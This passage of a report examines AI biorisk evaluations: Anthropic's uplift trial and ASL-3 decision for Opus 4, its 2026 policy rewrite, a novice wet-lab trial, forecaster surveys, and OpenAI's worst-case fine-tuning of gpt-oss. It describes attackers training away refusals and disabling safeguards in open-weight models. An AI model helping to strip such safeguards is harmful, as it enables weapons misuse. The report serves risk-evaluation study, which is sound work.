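A much larger trial could have settled whether the model's uplift was below the limit. Suppose Anthropic had wanted at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true uplift was at the limit, and a 20% chance of failing to clear one whose true uplift was 2.53. If the ± figures are standard deviations, it would have needed about 190 people per group. With nine per group, it could clear a model only if the measured uplift was about 2 or less.

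Sonnet 4 was under that mark. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the trial cleared Sonnet 4 and was inconclusive about Opus 4, which matches the safeguards Anthropic chose. If they are margins of error, Sonnet 4 is borderline, because it would just pass the 5% rule but its 95% interval still contains 2.8. Anthropic published neither an interval for the uplift nor a rule for how close to the limit was too close. It wrote only that Opus 4's result was "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. The interval supports this conclusion, but a reader who knew the 2.8 limit and the 2.53 score beforehand would probably have predicted the opposite decision.

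### Why Anthropic added the safeguards

Anthropic weighed the trial together with its other biology tests. The main ones for this threshold were:

| Test | Level of concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Two long virology tasks that the model does itself, scored over five attempts | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
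| Questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Long conversations with biosecurity experts | No fixed level | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in level on one of the long tasks but scored far below the level of concern on the weapons questions, where it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered the weapons test unreliable because people graded it by hand. In explaining the decision, the company stressed the long tasks and the conversations with experts. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

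By this point, another model beating the experts' average on the troubleshooting questions did not affect the decision, because Sonnet 3.7 had already done so and had still run under ASL-2.

On both long tasks, Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80%, the range that was supposed to prompt more evaluation. Anthropic noted that this was below the level that would rule the threshold in. But the company added safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule the threshold out, and by that reasoning these two tasks alone would not have cleared Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 lighter safeguards based on the whole set of tests and the experts' view that it was much like Sonnet 3.7, a judgment that no published rule would have produced.

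Anthropic said explicitly that it had not found Opus 4 to be over the threshold, and it called ASL-3 a precautionary and provisional step. That step is easy to defend with the earlier arithmetic of expected losses. Anthropic later said that it had put the safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. If a safeguard costs fairly little and the harm could be enormous, the break-even probability of danger is very low, and a trial with nine people per group can't bring the estimated probability below it.

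### Epoch AI's criticism, and the case for precaution

Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI developers' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Anthropic had the best disclosure. It described ten biology tests for Opus 4, compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini, and was the only company to state a level of concern for individual tests. Even so, Ho and Berg found that readers mostly have to trust results from companies with an incentive to test too little.

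The planning trial was one of their examples. Anthropic doesn't explain where the limits of 2.8 and 5 came from and doesn't publish the marking scheme. An uplift of 5 times on a baseline of 25% would require an average score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest uplift the trial could have shown was 4 times, so no result could have reached the level of significant added risk. The card also gives the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that raw uplift is the gain divided by the score with the model, which would make 0.8 the same as 5 times and equally unreachable.

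The flaw had little effect on this decision, because an uncertain result and a result above the upper limit both led to ASL-3. But it would matter a great deal to anyone using the trial to show that the danger was real.

A deeper objection is that a two-day writing exercise barely measures two obstacles that people often point to when they doubt that chatbots can help amateurs make weapons. One is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. The other is the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

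Ho and Berg think that sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists don't treat it as clearly more important than the other obstacles. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people. Participants with Claude did no better at basic laboratory tasks than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many people think. The pilot is weak evidence because it was small and the tasks were simple, and the company went on to co-sponsor a much larger laboratory trial.

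Ho and Berg conclude that the existing tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they think Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards. The tests show that such help is plausible, nothing rules it out, and better tests are slow and expensive. This precautionary argument is a sound reason for a single decision. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. These attempts make the false negative more than a theoretical worry, though they don't show how much the model would have helped.

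The argument is weaker as a basis for a policy that runs for years. Once models pass all the quick tests, every new model is "not ruled out", and the tests no longer help with the decision. Precaution then becomes permanent by default. That may be fine when the safeguards are light, but Anthropic's policy attached much more burdensome consequences to the next thresholds.

### The policy rewrite of February 2026

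Nine months after the decision on Opus 4, Anthropic still couldn't say whether its models had crossed the threshold. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and cited it as one of three reasons for replacing the policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it would not only apply its own safeguards but also take its evidence to governments and other developers and ask them to act. But a company that is itself unsure can make only a weak case to others. Anthropic's second reason was that politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, so government action on AI safety was slow. The third was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. A RAND report had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher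 levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic also listed what the old thresholds had achieved. It had built better filters because it needed to meet ASL-3, and the standard had proved workable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Laws in California and New York, and the code of practice under the EU AI Act, now require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

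With the full set of safeguards now only a recommendation to the whole industry, the company's own promises are more modest. They include keeping at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Two new kinds of document carry much of the weight that the thresholds used to carry:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress toward them and says that they are not hard commitments.
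- A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the precautions work. It then gives an overall judgment of the risk and the reasons for going ahead.

Under the old policy, the company said in advance what it would do if it found that a model had certain capabilities. With a Risk Report, it decides afterward and explains its decision. Readers can judge the explanation, but they can no longer check whether the company did what it had said it would do at a given threshold, except where the modest promises apply.

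### Did the commitments give way when they began to bind?

Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, presents it as fixing a design flaw. He thinks a public goal motivates a company most when it is ambitious but achievable. Making the ASL-3 filters hard to get around was such a goal. It took cooperation from many departments, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something very similar to the policy. He is unsure, though, whether the result justified so much effort.

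The next levels had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky also thinks a pause by one company would be a mistake while the evidence is ambiguous, because some competitors would take advantage of it and the public would see it as a false alarm.

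GovAI's two authors disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise to pause and carry it out, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment that nobody would follow. They also welcomed the Risk Reports for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally, since such models can be dangerous before any customer sees them.

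But GovAI's researchers have substantial reservations. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would get the same attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They argue that if the real obstacle is the competitive disadvantage of acting alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

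Critics say that the commitments held while they were cheap and gave way once they began to bind. The history of the policy gives them some support:

- The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.
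- On May 14, 2025, in the month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard. The old wording left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording left out all sophisticated insiders.
- The promise to pause disappeared when the company's leaders thought they might soon reach the next thresholds.

The timing fits the charge, but the motive is harder to establish. The escape clause had always made the promise conditional, and Anthropic had not broken the policy when it openly rewrote it. The company also kept the one set of safeguards it had already had to put in place. But many people understood the old policy as a binding promise to pause, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. People who relied on the promise, perhaps when deciding to work for the company or to support self-regulation, have a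 fair complaint even if the new policy is better.

The dispute is partly about the purpose of a commitment. Karnofsky is right to drop an impossible target if the purpose is to get useful work done inside a company. But a commitment can also be meant to stop a company from rationalizing a dangerous release, and in that case it is most valuable when keeping it is painful. The old policy was meant to serve both purposes. The ASL-3 decision tested only the first, because Anthropic could comply without giving up a release.

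### The threshold since the rewrite

Anthropic has revised the policy several more times. Version 3.1 states more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026.

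The question Anthropic faced over Opus 4 now matters less. Version 3.0 divided chemical and biological weapons into non-novel ones, which already exist in some form, and novel ones. The ASL-3 protections remain the response to non-novel weapons, so attention has moved to novel ones. A model meets the threshold for novel weapons, roughly, if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design one. Version 3.3 revised the threshold's wording in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists updates to this threshold and to the separate one for AI research.

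Anthropic still runs planning trials, but it has reported at least one of them differently. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. This measure avoids a ratio with a small, noisy denominator. It is also closer to the concern, since one workable plan is more dangerous than a higher average among plans that would all fail. But the result depends heavily on who the graders are. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, warns that some of these evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

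Anthropic has also kept its precautionary approach. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap* reports that the company judged Claude Mythos 5 to be over the threshold for non-novel weapons and under the one for novel weapons, but applied protective measures for both. The article argues that developers are biased toward concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold because a crossing is hard to prove. It suggests intermediate warning levels that would make developers more cautious in uncertain cases. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 worked like an informal warning level.

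Anthropic's August Risk Report revealed that its biological weapons filters had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. For eleven months, then, Anthropic had only partly carried out its decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards. No capability test could have detected this, because the fault was in how the decision was implemented. The disclosure gives some support for Karnofsky's view that a company reports more honestly when an admission doesn't automatically trigger a penalty, but it is also a reason to have someone outside the company check.

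Zvi Mowshowitz critically reviews the same document in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He likes that the document covers both the total risk and the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers' models already pose, but he complains that it concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions. This kind of failure is to be expected when reasoning replaces a rule, because a concession doesn't oblige anyone to act differently.

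One goal in the Roadmap still follows part of the older approach. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Unlike many safety promises, the goal had a measurable standard and a deadline. However, Anthropic graded the result itself, and no release or training run depended on it.

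Anthropic did hold back a model in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes the pressure on the company at the time. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

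Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of this sort of policy. The six-week delay doesn't quite contradict him, since Amodei presented it as a voluntary choice to meet a higher standard of safety, and six weeks may not count as significant. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

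In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he calls for legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic stopped making this if-then commitment for itself in February, and the legislation would impose it on both Anthropic and its competitors.

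## The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Anthropic's planning trial measured how well people could write a plan for making a weapon. Carrying out a plan takes laboratory skill, and by early 2025 researchers disagreed about how much of that skill a chatbot could supply. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026) notes that it was still unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

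In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran an eight-week randomised controlled trial of AI help for 153 novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and that they were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

The team registered its main outcome and statistical test in advance, but the paper gives no rule for what decision should follow from the result. Staff from six AI companies helped design the trial, and one of its three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the paper reports no promise by any of them to add or remove a safeguard depending on the result. Anthropic had already turned on its stricter filters a month before the trial began. Agreeing on a threshold would also have been hard,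 since Hong and colleagues report no consensus on how much help for novices is enough to matter.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with firewalls blocking AI tools. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, so the groups differed only in their access to it.

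The trial had five tasks and ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Three core tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement task. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

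After the trial, the team lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success, because it had given participants too little material to reach the original level. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. The staff who made these changes didn't yet know which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favor a result.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table combines the intervals from the paper with the rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

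| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: handling liquids | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core: producing a virus | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
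| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, with AI users succeeding about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users and 62.5% of the others grew the cells successfully, a statistically significant difference. However, the team compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive that multiple comparisons create.

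AI users did get further through the work. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step, except the last one in assembling DNA. The team also fitted a model that pools all five tasks. The model's estimate is that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it is weaker evidence than the main outcome because the team chose the analysis after seeing the data.

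### Which effects the trial ruled out

The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The trial ruled out a gap that large (21.6 points), since the upper end of the interval for the difference was 6.9 points. It couldn't rule out much smaller gaps because so few people succeeded. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

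A gain of 6.9 percentage points would mean about one extra success for every 14 or 15 novices who tried. That would be a modest benefit for most skills, but perhaps not for one that could contribute to a pandemic. However, the trial's tasks were only a simplified part of what an attacker would have to do.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and making the trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result is not significant, it recommends testing whether the effect is within limits set in advance, because "no significant difference" can mean that the study was too small. Its example of a worrying effect is a fivefold uplift. If 6.6% of unaided novices succeed, a trial would need about 55 people per group to detect that uplift, so Active Site's trial was large enough to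 do so. Detecting a twofold uplift would take about 530 per group.

The ratio for the core tasks has an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial would have cleared the mid-2025 models with a limit of 5 and, narrowly, with the limit of 2.8 from Anthropic's planning trial, although that limit applied to scores on a written plan, so the comparison is only illustrative. With a limit of 2, the result would have been inconclusive. The choice of outcome also matters, because the interval for producing a virus reaches 3.29, which is above Anthropic's limit. Without a threshold set beforehand, people who thought the models were harmless and people who thought they were dangerous could both interpret the result as support for their view.

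### Why AI didn't help more

Some of the evidence fits the view that laboratory skill is hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that people thought depended on watching an expert.

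Many participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although pictures can help diagnose problems. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to grow the cells.

Bad advice was probably another cause. Participants began the DNA task by choosing materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 AI users who had requested the right materials had also requested wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original analysis implied a rate of 21% (12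 of 56), which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

The reanalysis, by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models. It doesn't show that the participants would have succeeded with better advice, since they might have failed later for another reason.

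The trial could be misleading in either direction, even for the models it tested. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies, which a real attacker would have to acquire. But an attacker could spend more than 156 hours, or use software that other people had built around the models. According to METR's post, nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

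### What the forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median predictions for completing the core tasks.

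| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were furthest off, mostly because they greatly overestimated what beginners could do without AI. Their own experience may have made it harder for them to see how difficult the work is for a beginner, although 17 people is a small sample.

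All the predicted gaps, from 8 to 15 percentage points, are larger than the trial's upper limit of 6.9. The forecasters may have been less wrong in relative terms, because the trial can't rule out a 2.25-fold uplift, which is what the predicted rise from 12% to 27% amounts to. The trial clearly showed that they overestimated how many novices would succeed. It is much less clear that they overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

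The forecasters also estimated the risk that, in 2028, people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Turning a result into a risk figure

More usefully for a decision-maker, Parry and colleagues asked how the risk would change with different results from a 2026 repeat of the trial. The answers let a decision-maker work backward from the cost of a precaution to a threshold. The last column below assumes that an outbreak would do exactly $1 trillion of damage.

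| Core-task success with AI in a repeat trial | Median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | $3 billion |
| 25% | 0.7% | $7 billion |
| 50% | 1.3% | $13 billion |

Suppose a set of precautions would prevent every such outbreak and cost $6 billion a year. They are worthwhile if the risk is above 0.6%. On a straight line between the first two rows, the risk reaches 0.6% when 20% of AI users succeed, so the rule would be to adopt the precautions at 20% or more. If 5% of the internet group succeeds, the gap between the groups at that threshold is 15 points, the same gap METR's post uses as its example of a larger effect in a future trial. A trial as large as the 2025 one would have a better than 80% chance of detecting it.

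Real precautions would prevent only some outbreaks, so they would have to be cheaper or the threshold would have to be higher. The forecasters may also have treated a high success rate as a sign of rapid AI progress in general. If so, safeguards on the tested models would not remove all of the added risk.

The biggest problem is that the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of their risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If an increase in AI users' success from 5% to 25% raised every estimate in the same proportion as the median, the added expected loss would be about $67 million at the bottom of that range and $13 billion at the top. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the results and each other's answers. A narrower range makes it easier to agree on a threshold, but reading each other's answers can also lead forecasters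 to make the same mistakes.

The forecasters' median prediction for the AI group in a repeat trial was well below 20%, at 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If those predictions were fully trusted, another trial in 2026 would have little value, because no plausible result would reach the threshold. But the forecasters had just been wrong about the first trial, and they made these predictions before the reanalysis of the models' mistakes came out.

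### Four new models in eight weeks

Developers usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to a planned release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and by METR's count companies launched four new frontier models in that time. The team gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they came out, but Opus 4.1 arrived only four days before the end. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. In the earlier invented example, where delay cost $1 million a week, even a good test was not worth a six-week wait.

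The trial cost $1.9 million. METR's post compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. A benchmark is cheap to run again on a new model, but one used mainly to show that models are worse than experts loses most of its value once models overtake the experts, often within months. According to the post, skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial needed four people for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an additional model in the same trial is fairly easy.

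The post suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release. Developers would still test each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show how far to trust the scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula for the time between trials:

predicted uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights, β, from past trials. A developer could then enter a new model's scores and run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is above a set limit.

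Two trials a year would produce only four results in two years, each perhaps as uncertain as the 2025 one, and four such results aren't enough to estimate even two or three weights reliably. Benchmarks also stop being useful as predictors once every new model passes them. Measures of partial progress, such as the 22 steps, would give more precise estimates, but someone would still have to show that they predict success at the whole procedure. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a project funded by the foundation on how closely benchmark scores track what people can do in a real laboratory.

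Twice-yearly trials, like tests run after a model's release, only work if the developer can reverse the release. METR's post suggests that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its filters, but not if the potential harm between trials is too great or the gap is too long. If a new eight-week trial starts every six months, a model released just after one begins could be in use for about eight months before the next one ends.

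METR's post also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, and to think about which results would require using them. Filters against biological weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company starts only after an alarming result, it must either delay its next model or release it without adequate protection. Running filters early also lets the company reduce how many legitimate scientists the filters block.

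Switching on an existing filter is much easier than building one in a hurry, so a smaller chance of danger is enough to justify it. A company that already has a filter should often run it without waiting for a trial, and use the trial to decide whether to relax it.

### Later trials

The clearest result from 2026 comes from a study of work done entirely on computers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI did much better than those with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the AI group was 4.16 times as accurate as the internet group. It compares this with the Active Site result and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than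 with physical laboratory work.

The two trials are compatible, but the contrast between digital and physical work is less sharp than it appears. In Active Site's trial, many AI users went wrong at a step they could have done on a computer, so better digital help might also lead to more successes in the laboratory. Only another laboratory trial with newer models can test this, and Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial.

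Before releasing its Beam model, the AI developer Reflection ran a small planning exercise to find out whether the release would add to the risk from models that people could already use. That is a sensible question for a release decision. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3, in an exercise where novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Those are reasons to call the result inconclusive. Following Vaccaro and colleagues' advice to set limits beforehand would prevent this mistake.

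Trials with novices also leave out well-resourced teams that might design a novel weapon, a group Anthropic now worries about more. METR's post predicts that trials with such teams will be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before, and the research needs closer oversight. It recommends that researchers start piloting those designs now. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

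## OpenAI's tests before releasing open model weights

Laboratory trials that run twice a year suit a developer that can tighten its filters after a bad result. OpenAI gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b when it published their weights on August 5, 2025. Anyone could then download the models, retrain them and run them where OpenAI couldn't monitor their use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add safeguards or revoke access after release.

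OpenAI had planned to release its open model weights in July. About a week before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay for more safety tests and gave no new date (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). He wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

A developer that keeps a model's weights closed can still release them later, but releasing them is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. The asymmetry makes testing before release much more valuable. In the earlier invented example, the developer of a closed model did better to test after release than to delay the release, because it could still act on the result. With open weights, a test that finishes after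 release can't change the decision to release, so the developer should wait for the result.

The harm also lasts longer when nobody can stop it. If that raised the expected harm in the example from $100 million to $300 million, the break-even probability of danger would fall from 15% to 5%. A developer that estimated a 10% chance of danger should keep the weights private unless a test brought its estimate below 5%. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Withholding weights has drawbacks too, because open models let outside researchers study the weights directly and let people who defend computer networks run a capable model on their own machines.

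### Testing the model an attacker could make

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the study that informed OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, points out that refusal rates measure only the released version and that attackers can train the refusals away. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that people had already modified numerous open models to do harmful tasks or disable their safeguards.

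On a set of long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored 0% as shipped because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's worst-case training, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Testing only the shipped model would have measured its tendency to refuse and revealed little about what its weights could do.

OpenAI therefore modified its own model as an attacker might. It trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few real attackers could match. They didn't test AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss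 was far from dangerous in that area and that a little extra training wouldn't change that.

The threshold came from OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that they couldn't get otherwise and that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025 and still released it, because a closed product can have filters and monitoring. An open model at the same level would have had no such protection.

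### What OpenAI found

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with human experts, with OpenAI's closed model o3, and with three open models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used o3 as a substitute for the High threshold because OpenAI had judged it to be below that level. In biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to allow for attackers who get around its safeguards.

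| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

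SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, also ran four tests with OpenAI. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing.

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released version and shows o3 ahead on the same test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives o3 a lead of 1.2 points.

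The choice of expert score matters more. The 80% on the practical knowledge test is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question. The model card also lists a score of 63% for an 80th-percentile expert, which every model beat. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert for comparison on the unpublished protocols. If it had done the same on the knowledge test, the model would have beaten the experts on two of the four tests instead of one.

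The cybersecurity results were clearer. The retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and without help, neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a network. Extra training barely improved the scores, because most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

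OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after the worst-case training. Wallace and colleagues say their findings "contributed to" the decision to release the model. They describe that decision as holistic, with threat models and available safeguards also considered. They don't say which scores would have prevented the release.

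### What the outside reviewers changed

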